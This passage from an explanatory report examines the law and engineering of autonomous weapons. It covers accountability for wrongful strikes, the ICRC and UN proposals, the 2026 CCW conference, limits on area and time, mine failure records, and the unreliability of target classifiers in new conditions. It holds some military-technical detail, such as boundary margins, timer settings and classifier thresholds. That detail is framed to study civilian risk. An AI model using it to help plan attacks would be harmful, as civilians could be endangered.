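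The narrow reading requires someone to judge each strike but does not specify when. The British group Article 36, which brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into this debate in 2013, wanted such control over every individual attack. The sample order is unlawful if that means a new decision at the time of each strike, but it may be lawful if a commander can judge two future strikes in one sitting. The ICRC's condition makes the definition less important at launch, because a commander who has checked every possible strike has done enough on either reading. The condition cannot settle the duty to cancel, which depends on what happens later.

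The choice between "judgement" and "control" matters because a commander can finish judging before launch, whereas control suggests an ability to change what happens afterwards. The US government has preferred "judgment". The *Rolling text* (2025), draft rules from the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), combines the two as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It treats limits on targets, time, area and number of engagements as one means of control, so limits fixed before launch could count towards control.

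### Who answers for a wrongful attack

Suppose the weapon destroys the radar at 08:30 and kills 30 of the people resting beside it. The strike met all five clauses of the order, so nobody can blame a malfunction. Responsibility depends mainly on what people knew, or should have found out, before 06:00.

The state is the easiest party to hold responsible. Under the protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and it may have to pay compensation, but only for violations. If the commander took every feasible precaution and nobody could have foreseen the column of people, the launch may have been lawful, in which case the families have no claim under the law of war.

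Prosecuting the commander is harder. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if someone launches it intentionally, knowing that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. A commander who had reports of families moving along that road and left the window at four hours might meet this test. A commander who never asked about the road has probably breached the duty of precaution, but carelessness alone isn't normally a war crime. Superiors can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but that rule is little help here because a weapon cannot commit a crime.

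Other people may share the blame. Staff who extended the window from four hours to twelve helped plan the later attacks, so article 57 applies to them too. An engineer who accepted a high error rate for the radar classifier is further from the decision, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the engineer knew of any particular attack.

Diplomats disagree over whether this is a gap in the law. According to ThePrint, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the UN expert group, said in March 2026 that some participants want new rules to close what they see as accountability gaps. Others, he said, are content with existing law because it already places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines.

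Wars fought by people leave similar gaps in criminal responsibility. In 2015 the crew of a US gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, mistaking it for another building, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that none of them had meant to hit a hospital. Pre-delegation could widen the gap, since the people who set the limits may know less about each strike than that crew did. It could also make investigations easier, because a timestamped written order records what the commander allowed.

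In the draft *Rolling text*, the GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, that states must ensure individual accountability, and that they must have effective ways to investigate incidents. The draft does not make carelessness a crime, so a commander who never asked about the road would be no easier to prosecute.

### Proposals for binding limits

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 report by SIPRI and the ICRC, set out a practical scheme of three kinds of control in the absence of a treaty. A force can restrict the weapon's targets, area and period of operation. It can control the surroundings, for example with barriers and warnings that keep civilians away. It can also keep people supervising the weapon and able to intervene. A force that cannot supervise a weapon, perhaps because it expects jamming, therefore has to rely more on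 the first two kinds.

In May 2021, the ICRC called for binding law based on these ideas, and its later position paper repeats the main points. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately understand or predict, and those that target people. For all others, it wants the limits in the table below. The expert group's draft of 18 December 2025 addresses many of the same issues but is less strict.

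| | ICRC | GGE on LAWS, December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of target | Only objects that are military by nature | "Military objects" |
| Targeting people | Banned | No specific ban |
| Duration and area | Limits required | Limits recommended, with a defined perimeter |
| Scale | Limits required | Recommended limit on the number of engagements |
| Situation | Only where there are no civilians or civilian objects | No equivalent rule |
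| Stopping the weapon | Supervision, timely intervention and deactivation, with self-destruction where necessary | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or both |

Neither text gives any figures. The sample order would fit the expert group's draft well, since it specifies a perimeter, a period, a type of target and a maximum of two attacks. The draft also counts a weapon as autonomous even when a person has set its target parameters, so a government could not avoid the rules by citing the order. The same order would probably fail the ICRC's proposed limits on the situation of use, because a square of 100 square kilometres almost anywhere people live contains farms and roads. The ICRC's rule would still allow hunting for radars at sea, in empty desert or in districts whose inhabitants have left.

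The draft's wording is weaker than its list of limits suggests. It flatly prohibits using an autonomous weapon if users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires, but that largely restates existing law. The new material, including the limits on time, area and number, is worded only as what "States should" do. Under one useful provision, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission, but staff remain free to widen the limits.

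By July 2026, a new version of the text no longer restricted targets to military objects. The ICRC, which reads the earlier wording as covering only objects that are military by nature, asked the group in August to restore that restriction and add a ban on targeting people. The ICRC still considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair told a later meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus at the start of September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down", but also finds record support for negotiations.

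### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members had to decide in November whether to turn this work into a treaty. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Most members supported a slower version with a deadline of 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party could block either plan.

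Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, followed the drafting almost hour by hour. The proposed "protocol", which would be binding, became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, states were considering a text to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By 3:30 a.m. both had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", leaving its legal status open. States have until 2028 to do so, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

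Campaigners called this a failure. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that it might also be viewed less favorably. The verb in the mandate matters less than the headlines suggest. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and this led to a binding treaty. However, that committee's mandate specified a convention and the committee could proceed by vote, whereas the new mandate calls only for an instrument and every state has a veto.

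The main military powers resist binding rules to different degrees:

- Russia holds that existing law is sufficient. It blocked the conference's agenda on the opening day, and its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.
- The United States also relies on existing law and prefers non-binding measures. Løvold reports that it worked alongside Russia to weaken the text, though the objections in the last hours were Russia's. In 2025 it also voted against a separate UN resolution on military AI, having supported a similar one the year before. It warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.
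- China has said since 2018 that it favours banning fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. A 2022 working paper lists among their features that nobody can stop them once they start. A weapon with an off switch would escape such a ban. China abstained when a General Assembly committee voted on autonomous weapons in 2023, as Computer Weekly reported.
- India voted against that resolution. It regards a binding instrument as premature and wants to keep the subject within the CCW. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) accuses it of exploiting the consensus rule, along with Israel, Russia and the United States.

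Support for a treaty is broad but uneven. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 130 states in favour of a binding instrument. By early September, 76 states had backed negotiations based on the expert group's text. Seventy of them are parties to the CCW, a majority of its membership. Of the 26 countries that spoke most at the group's March session, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position.

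The General Assembly decides by majority, so a single state cannot block it. In autumn 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The previous year's committee vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the campaign's *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). These resolutions do not bind states, but the Assembly could open its own treaty talks. Willing governments could also negotiate outside the UN, as some did for the ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out of that ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons would bind the commander in the sample order only if the commander's government joined it.

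## Limits on area and time

The ICRC and the UN expert group both want limits on where and for how long an autonomous weapon may attack, but they leave the figures to commanders. To choose those figures, a commander needs to know how reliably the weapon can stay within limits on area and time, and how fast the risk grows as either limit is extended.

### How a boundary works

An area limit needs a boundary stored in the weapon's memory, an estimate of position, and a rule for what happens at the edge. The boundary is typically a list of corner coordinates, sometimes with no-attack zones inside it, such as a circle around a hospital.

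The boundary in the sample order applies to the target's position. A drone 200 metres inside the eastern boundary can detect a radar two kilometres outside it, so software that only keeps the drone inside could still allow it to attack targets outside. To locate the radar, the weapon combines a bearing and distance with its own estimated position, and both contain errors. Suppose the combined error, measured at right angles to the boundary, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 metres. A radar that appears to be exactly on the boundary then has an even chance of being outside it. To reduce that chance to one in 1,000, planners must forbid attacks on anything that appears to be within about 310 metres of the boundary. Applied to all four sides, this margin shrinks the square where attacks are allowed from 100 to 88 square kilometres. If the weapon loses satellite navigation,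 the error grows and the margin is no longer enough.

A searching drone can turn round at the edge of the square, but blast and fragments from a strike 30 metres inside that edge can reach a house on the other side. Planners therefore also need to assess a strip outside the square.

The area a weapon searches can differ greatly from the area where it could land. If a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour loses its steering with half an hour of fuel left, it could come down 50 kilometres away. A planner can load less fuel to limit both how long the drone can fly and how far it can go.

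Each scattered mine senses only what comes close to it, but nobody controls exactly where it falls. The US Gator system drops mines from aircraft, and an average Gator minefield measures 650 by 200 metres (13 hectares), according to an Army report cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the Army's Volcano dispenser can spread 960 mines over an area of about that size, and that the Army is testing an autonomous version.

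### How a weapon runs out of time

Fuel is the simplest time limit. A munition with four hours of fuel cannot attack in the sixth hour, whatever its software does. The limit is imprecise, though, because wind and speed change how long the fuel lasts. A timer is more exact, but it depends on a start signal, a clock and a circuit that still works when the time runs out.

*Amended Protocol II* (1996), the treaty on mines and booby-traps attached to the CCW, defines several ways for a munition to stop working by itself. Self-destruction blows it up. Self-neutralisation makes it inoperable but leaves it in place. Self-deactivation happens when an essential part, such as the battery, runs out irreversibly. Self-deactivation is a good back-up because the battery goes flat even if the timer has failed, but it leaves explosive on the ground that a farmer cannot tell from a live mine. Self-destruction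 removes the mine, but the explosion may hurt someone.

US scatterable mines have limits on both area and time. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by Congress's auditor on landmines in the 1991 Gulf War, quotes the Army manual on how the mines work. A signal at launch starts the timer. After a short delay the mine tests its own circuits, and about 0.5% fail and destroy themselves immediately. The designers chose to have any timing error make the others explode early, so they should explode when 80 to 100% of the set time has passed. Mines with a four-hour setting therefore start to explode after 3 hours and 12 minutes.

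### Why area and time multiply

A larger area contains more things that the weapon could mistake for a target, and a longer window gives more of them time to appear. The two effects multiply:

expected wrongful attacks = r × A × T × p

The expected number of wrongful attacks is r × A × T × p, where r is the rate at which confusable objects appear per square kilometre per hour, A is the area in square kilometres, T is the time in hours, and p is the share of those objects that the weapon misidentifies and attacks. If r is 0.002, 0.2 such objects appear per hour in the sample order's 100 square kilometres, or 0.8 in four hours. If the weapon misidentifies and attacks 2% of them, the expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016, or about one in every 62 missions.

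| Area (km²) | Time (hours) | Expected wrongful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4 | 0.016 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.008 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 12 | 0.048 |
| 200 | 12 | 0.096 |

Staff who triple the time limit one week and double the area limit the next may consider each change modest, but the two changes together multiply the risk by six.

Halving the window halves the risk only if objects arrive evenly, which traffic rarely does. Suppose the same 0.8 expected arrivals are split into 0.05 in each of the first two hours, 0.6 between 08:00 and 09:00, and 0.1 in the last hour. Closing the window at 08:00 cuts the expected number of mistaken attacks from 0.016 to 0.002, but opening it at 08:00 instead, which also halves it, cuts the number only to 0.014. Similarly, removing 50 square kilometres of marsh from the area achieves little if every vehicle uses the one road through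 the other half. Objects already in the square at 06:00 add a risk that depends on area but hardly at all on time, unless the weapon examines them repeatedly. With an independent 2% chance of error at each look, ten looks at one harmless transmitter would give an 18% chance of an attack on it.

However, errors are seldom independent. A classifier that confuses one civilian transmitter with type K will probably confuse every transmitter of that model. If the average error rate really is 2%, this clustering leaves the expected number of wrongful attacks at 0.016, but it makes a mission with two wrongful attacks far more likely than if errors were independent. The limit of two attacks matters most when errors cluster. A worse problem is that the 2% comes from tests, and the district may contain a transmitter model that the testers never tried.

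### When an authorisation goes out of date

The formula counts only mistaken targets. It leaves out cases where the limits have become outdated, such as when people stop to rest beside a radar that the weapon has identified correctly. If something relevant changes near the site at random, once every ten hours on average, the chance that nothing has changed after t hours is e^(−t/10), which is 90% after one hour, 67% after four and 30% after twelve.

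A ceasefire invalidates the whole envelope at once. If it begins at 08:00 and the envelope runs until 10:00, every attack in those two hours is wrong, even an accurate one in an empty field. An advance by friendly forces should be easier to foresee, since the commander's own side plans it, but it still causes trouble. GAO found that some US commanders in the Gulf War were reluctant to lay mines where their own troops might have to pass. The services attributed no US casualties to US mines, but 142 casualties came from mines or unexploded munitions of unknown or misidentified types, and some of those weapons may have been American.

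Target records can be years out of date. On 28 February 2026, missiles hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 165 people. According to Just Security, a preliminary US inquiry concluded that American forces were probably responsible and that the error came from outdated intelligence. The case shows that an old judgement can stay in use after the facts have changed, though it isn't evidence about autonomous target selection, because commanders had approved strikes on a preselected list. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to US media reports relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main database. Some staff at US Central Command had expected their battlefield software, Maven,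 to flag outdated entries. Its maker, Palantir, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data.

The databases also contained warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, by CNN's Cohen, cites sources who say senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency". An expiry date that only produces a warning is therefore weak protection when commanders are in a hurry. An automated weapon could offer better protection because its software can treat an expired check as "unknown", which means no attack under the sample order. That protection would depend on who is allowed to enter a later date.

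If jamming blocks a recall signal, a weapon in flight will continue its attack even if new intelligence shows that it should stop. With a renewal link, the weapon instead receives authority for a short period at a time, such as 30 minutes, and loses it unless a new signal arrives. This is safer for civilians, but it also lets the enemy stop the attack by jamming the link, and the commander in the sample order expects jamming.

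The remaining option is a short fixed window, which needs no recall link. Four one-hour missions, each following a new check of the ground, could cover the same morning as one four-hour mission. The chance that the latest check still holds would then never fall below 90%. The force would need more launches and reconnaissance flights, and would have gaps in coverage between missions. For targets near places where people live, this is still better than a long window with a recall link that may not work.

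### The record of mines that switch themselves off

An expiry time protects people only if the mechanism behind it works, and mines provide an unusually long record on this. *Amended Protocol II* requires that no more than 10% of activated anti-personnel mines delivered by aircraft or artillery fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently and 10% of mines fail to self-destruct, a back-up that works 99% of the time is enough to meet the second limit.

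Hand-laid mines must meet the same standard unless they are inside a marked, monitored and fenced area. Certain directional mines, which throw fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees, may stand without a fence for up to 72 hours, but only right beside the unit that placed them and with soldiers watching the area. The treaty sets no percentages for remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines, which need self-destruction or self-neutralisation, with a back-up, only "to the extent feasible". Forces must record the estimated area of any remotely delivered minefield, the number and type of mines, the time of laying and the self-destruction period. They must also warn civilians who may be affected, unless circumstances do not permit.

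US forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the Gulf War, five years before the treaty set these figures. It was the largest combat test of such mines up to that time. Their timers ran for 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The Pentagon put the reliability of self-destruction at 99.99%, which implies about 12 failures. According to GAO, a contractor clearing one of Kuwait's seven sectors reported 1,977 failures.

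The contractor's count is flawed because it includes 746 anti-tank mines of an artillery-fired type, and the Pentagon says it fired only 432 of that type. Gator mines allow a cleaner comparison. US aircraft dropped 116,770 of them, and the contractor found 1,046 that had failed, or 0.9%. This is roughly 90 times the promised rate. The true rate is probably higher, because the contractor's figure covers failures in a single sector, while the total covers all the Gators dropped in the war.

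Commenting on the report, the Department of Defense objected that GAO had confused unexploded ordnance with landmines and so overstated the mines' failure rate. The objection may be valid for some of the report's wider discussion of failed munitions, but the Gator figure counts only mines. The department offered no count of its own, and its programme manager for mines, who had visited the clearance operation, thought the operation's records were thorough and accurate.

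Test results for self-destructing mines vary widely depending on what is measured. Almost 67,000 were tested at a proving ground over 14 years, and none remained live. But according to the Army's own manual, 2 to 5% fail to self-destruct as intended, and an Army study in 2000 found failure rates of over 7% and over 10% for two versions of the artillery-fired anti-tank mine. In a test of the Volcano system, 66 of 564 mines failed, but only one was a dud that could still explode. According to Army manuals, sand, snow, slopes, vegetation and hard surfaces all make the mines less reliable, and a proving ground may have none of these conditions.

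A failure rate of 0.9%, or even 5%, would satisfy the treaty's 10% limit, so the Gulf War mines may have met the later legal standard for self-destruction while falling far short of the Pentagon's promise. It is unclear whether they met the standard for 120 days, because a mine that failed to explode may still have had a dead battery. Clearance workers treated every unexploded mine as dangerous. Some described what they took to be Gators exploding without any apparent trigger more than a year after the war, when a ceasefire had already ended everyone's authority to attack.

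A working timer can still endanger people who don't know its setting. In March 2026, photographs showed what appeared to be Gator anti-tank mines in a village near Shiraz, Iran. Gator mines have the same three timer settings as in 1991, according to The War Zone's *Is the U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines to Stop Iranian Missile Launchers*. The villagers could not know whether a mine beside the road would explode that night or in two weeks. US Central Command declined to tell CBS News whether it had used the mines. In its letter *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch asks the Pentagon what warnings it gave and what its current mine policy is.

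### A bomb with a very short search

The CBU-105 Sensor Fuzed Weapon avoids most of the problem of outdated limits because it searches only while its parts are in the air. Little can change on the ground in that short time, and the search cannot stray far from the point of release. An aircraft drops the bomb over suspected vehicles, and the bomb releases ten canisters, each holding four submunitions called "skeets". According to the manufacturer's data sheet, which Human Rights Watch summarised in 2016, the skeets sense and classify a target such as an armoured vehicle. They explode above the ground and fire a jet of metal downwards.

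Under a 2008 policy, the United States exempted cluster munitions from a planned ban if they left less than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. The CBU-105 releases submunitions called skeets, some of which may find no target. It met the standard in laboratory settings, according to Mother Jones' *How US Cluster Bombs Banned by Most Countries Ended Up in Yemen*. After the Saudi-led coalition used the weapon in Yemen in 2015, Human Rights Watch found remnants at attack sites and concluded that it appeared to miss the standard.

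The evidence from Yemen is weaker than the Gulf War count because nobody knows how many skeets the coalition dropped. A few unexploded skeets prove little, since each bomb carries 40 and, at a 1% failure rate, about one bomb in three would leave at least one behind if failures were independent. They may not be, because a canister that fails to release its skeets produces four duds at once. Bombs that meet the 1% standard can still leave many duds in total. Textron, the manufacturer, won a contract in 2013 to make 1,300 of these bombs for Saudi Arabia. They would carry 52,000 skeets, and a 1% failure rate would leave 520 unexploded.

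The standard also measures only whether a skeet explodes, so one that misidentifies a farmer's lorry as an armoured vehicle and fires at it counts as a success.

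## Limits on the class of target

A weapon can check a limit on area or time using its position and a clock. A limit on the class of target is harder to check, because no sensor measures what an object is. The software has to infer the class from a target profile, which Moyes (2019) defines in *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy* as the set of conditions under which such a weapon applies force. A commander who orders attacks on "rocket launchers" therefore authorises attacks on whatever matches the profile, which may include a crane lorry and exclude a launcher under a tarpaulin.

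### How a machine represents a class

The simplest profiles are signatures, which are ranges that a signal must fall within. A sea mine can require a certain engine sound, and a radar-homing munition can require a certain pattern of radio pulses. An engineer can read a signature line by line and work out which objects will match it.

A template stores a shape or a pattern of heat, for example the outline of a tank with a warm engine at the rear. The software moves the template across the image, turns and scales it, and scores how well the two match. The score drops when the object differs from the stored view, such as when the turret points sideways or the engine has been off all night.

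Developers train an image classifier on many labelled images instead of writing a description of the target. Training adjusts the neural network's internal numbers until its outputs agree with the labels. For a new image, the network produces a score for every class in its training set. The software accepts the highest-scoring class only if its score exceeds a confidence threshold. If the threshold is 0.90, the software accepts an object as a launcher at a score of 0.93 but not at 0.88.

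A score of 0.93 means a 93% chance that the object is a launcher only if testers have confirmed that 93% of objects with this score were launchers in similar conditions. In the usual design, the scores across the known classes add up to one, so a vehicle of an unfamiliar type can score highly as one of those classes.

| Profile | Measured | Inferred | Assumed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radio signature | Frequency and timing of pulses | A certain type of radar is transmitting | The enemy is operating it |
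| Heat template | Infrared radiation from each point in view | The object is a tank | The tank is the enemy's, and its crew is still fighting |
| Image classifier | Brightness and colour of each pixel | The object is a rocket launcher | The training images resemble today's scene |

Tests can reveal errors of inference because testers know what each object was. The assumptions are harder to test because many concern facts the image cannot show, such as who owns a tank seen through an infrared camera.

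### Why an accurate classifier can be wrong half the time

Suppose there are 1,000 vehicles in the permitted area and 10 of them are rocket launchers. The classifier detects 90% of launchers and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for launchers. It therefore correctly identifies 9 launchers and mistakes about 10 of the other 990 vehicles for launchers, so only about 48% of its launcher identifications are correct.

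The general formula is:

share correct = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false alarm rate, and b is the base rate, the share of vehicles that are launchers. If developers cut f to 0.1% and keep d at 90%, the classifier mistakes only about one ordinary vehicle for a launcher, and about 90% of its identifications are correct. But developers don't control b, and the enemy can lower it by driving launchers out of the district. If only one of the 1,000 vehicles is a launcher, about half of the improved classifier's identifications are again wrong.

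Developers can reduce false alarms by building a better classifier, which is slow, or by raising the threshold, which takes seconds but misses more real targets. The figures below are invented, but the pattern they show is typical.

| Threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed | Other vehicles matched | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 9 | 1 | 9.9 | 48% |
| 0.95 | 7 | 3 | 1.0 | 88% |
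| 0.99 | 4 | 6 | 0.1 | 98% |

The strictest threshold protects ordinary drivers best, but it leaves six launchers in action. If those launchers are firing at a city, failing to destroy them also leads to civilian deaths. If the commander only wants to clear a route for one raid, the aircraft may be able to fly round them. The right threshold therefore depends on the mission, so a manufacturer cannot set one for all customers.

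A limit on the number of attacks caps the harm but does not make each attack more likely to be correct. If a weapon attacks the first two matches it finds and 48% of matches are correct, the chance that it hits at least one ordinary vehicle is more than three in four. If 90% are correct, the chance is still about one in five.

Very low false alarm rates are also hard to demonstrate. If testers show the classifier n independent vehicles that are not targets and it makes no mistakes, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. Repeated frames of the same vehicle do not count as independent vehicles. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 independent vehicles without an error, and to show that it is below 0.01%, they need about 30,000.

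### Recognition in new conditions

The calculation also assumes that error rates from testing hold where the weapon is used, and recent research gives strong reasons to doubt this.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds images from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. The main benchmark for more than 25 years has been MSTAR, a US collection of images of ten types of military vehicle. Networks now score about 99% on it. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of every image, removing the vehicle. A network trained on the remaining border still identified the right vehicle 73% of the time, against 10% for guessing. The ground around the vehicles evidently differed enough between types to reveal which one had been there.

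*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. The best network reached 96% when the training and test images came from the same mix of scenes. Ten methods trained on sandstone and bare-soil scenes scored between 13% and 34% on city, factory and woodland scenes. In Shaya's version of this test, accuracy fell from 96.8% on the training scenes to 22.8% on the new ones. A network trained and tested on the vehicle alone reached 30.8% on the new scenes, so the background had been misleading.

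Accuracy also falls as the viewing angle moves away from those in the training images. Shaya varied the radar's downward viewing angle and found an average accuracy of 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. In a further experiment, 30 vehicle types had training images from the test angle and ten did not. When the gap for those ten was 45 degrees, the network identified them correctly only 9% of the time and assigned almost 90% of their images to one of the other 30 types, when the safe answer would have been "unknown".

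None of these figures predicts a particular weapon's error rate, because telling 40 civilian models apart is harder than telling a launcher from a car. But they show that a high score on familiar ground is weak evidence of how well a system will perform on unfamiliar ground.

Detectors that use camera images have similar weaknesses. Much of the recent open research comes from the Dutch research organisation TNO, and it mostly reports mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 for finding objects, labelling them and drawing accurate boxes around them. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles. Its score fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. The score was lowest for foliage (54.1), followed by netting (60.4) and multi-spectral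 camouflage (75.4), which is meant to defeat several kinds of sensor.

Adding artificial camouflage to some of the training photographs raised the overall score to 69.9, recovering less than half of the loss. The vehicles were mostly close and clearly visible, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The types included the Russian T-90 and the German Leopard 2, which could be on opposite sides of a battle.

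Infrared cameras work in the dark, but a vehicle's heat pattern depends on factors such as recent engine use and earlier weather. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained a detector on three collections of aerial infrared images to find vehicles, but not to identify their type. It scored 63.3 on test images from the same collections, 50.8 on a similar new collection and 25.6 on one that drones had filmed from a much lower height. Adding real infrared images from that last setting to the training data raised the score there to 52.3, but a force may have no such images from territory the enemy holds.

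Bad weather can remove nearly all the benefit of specialised training. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, adapted a general image model to 18 types of military vehicle by retraining only its final stage. Accuracy on clear pictures rose from 55.6% to 88.0%. The researchers then covered growing shares of each picture with simulated snow. Averaged over all levels of cover, the original model kept 54% of its accuracy on clear pictures and the adapted one kept 36%, which left them with average accuracies of about 30% and 32%. These averages include pictures that the snow covers completely, which no model could classify, but both models were given the same test.

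*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available detectors on STORE, a private European military dataset that includes snow, rain and vehicles partly behind trees. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles. The best scored 29.3 on a lenient measure, and none reached 10 on a stricter one for small objects seen from the air. These detectors had no military training data, so an armed force could get better results with its own images. Some of the apparent errors were trivial, such as a box that left out a tank's gun barrel.

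In tests on civilian traffic, *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) found that night made both detections and confidence scores less stable than fog or rain did. A confidence threshold of 0.95 that testers chose by day may therefore let through more errors after dark. Combining sensors may help. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) uses 3,726 sets of images from three kinds of sensor and treats metal and plastic tanks as separate classes, which is useful against decoys.

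Shaya proposes a safeguard that does not require a better network. The software can compare the angle from which an image was taken with those in its library and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large. An unsupervised weapon cannot refer images to an analyst, but under the sample order "unknown" counts as "false", so it could hold fire instead. Planners could add similar conditions for terrain, season and light. Each condition would rule out some real targets, but leaving the conditions out is worse. If the false alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 1% when the weapon moves from tested fields to an untested town, the share of identifications that are correct drops from 90% to 48%, and the confidence scores may not reflect the drop.

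### A correct match may not be a lawful target

Even a perfect classifier would establish only what an object is, while its status under the law of war also depends on its role in the fighting. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal character, and confirming that the particular object is the target in question. People can decide before launch that rocket launchers are military objectives, but they cannot confirm in advance that the object the sensor will detect is a launcher "rather than an ice-cream van" (Sari, *Target Selection by Machines*, Lieber Institute, 2026). The weapon has to do that, so its false alarm rate matters legally as well as technically.

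A target profile covers most of what matters in deciding whether to attack a tank. The ICRC counts tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships among the objects that are military by nature. Their status rarely changes between launch and strike, and few civilian objects resemble them. Exceptions include a tank in a museum or one that friendly troops have captured, but planners can often find out about these beforehand.

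A truck or bus that carries soldiers is a military objective only because of that use, and its shape and heat change little when the use ends. The ICRC warns that a weapon meant for utility trucks commandeered by soldiers could easily attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. A more accurate classifier would not help, because both trucks belong to the same class. The law also presumes, in case of doubt, that an object normally used for civilian purposes is civilian.

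People are harder still, because the signs that a soldier has surrendered or lost consciousness are often ambiguous. To a sensor, someone laying down a rifle and raising their hands may look much like someone about to fire. Governments also disagree about the signals. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. A civilian's protection from attack can also depend on intent. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them keeps that protection, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses it while taking part in hostilities.

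### The proposal to exclude people

These difficulties led the ICRC to propose banning autonomous attacks on people and limiting autonomous attacks on objects to those that are military by nature. It cites the ban on anti-personnel mines as a precedent for treating weapons against people more strictly than weapons against equipment. It also warns that using weapons that cannot recognise surrender, especially in swarms, could amount to denying quarter, the war crime of leaving no survivors. *Targeting people* (2019), by the British campaign group Article 36, also supports a ban on targeting people, but stresses that this alone would leave many other concerns unaddressed.

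The rule restricts only what may trigger an attack, so it does not protect the crew inside a tank. Drafters would also have to decide whether to allow target profiles for objects that can barely be separated from a person. A profile for military motorcycles, for example, is formally a profile of an object, but in practice it selects riders.

Sari argues that the ICRC's reasoning would make all autonomous weapons unlawful, including those the ICRC would allow. The ICRC holds that people must make every legal determination before activation, but nobody can verify a particular object before the weapon has found it. The criticism is sound, but it weakens the ICRC's general theory more than its proposal about people. That proposal can rest on the narrower point that a tank's profile contains nearly everything that makes it a target, whereas a soldier's profile leaves out wounds and surrender.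 One of Sari's own suggestions, programming weapons to disengage whenever an attack raises a legal question they cannot resolve, would have much the same effect, because today's weapons would then hardly ever fire at people.

Others may object that a ban would remain in force after the technical weakness behind it had been fixed. If a future system recognised surrender more reliably than frightened soldiers do, banning it could lead to more deaths. A performance standard would allow such a system, but someone would have to test it against the full range of ways people surrender or collapse, and no such test exists. The ICRC also thinks a ban would work best if states agreed on it before such weapons were developed.

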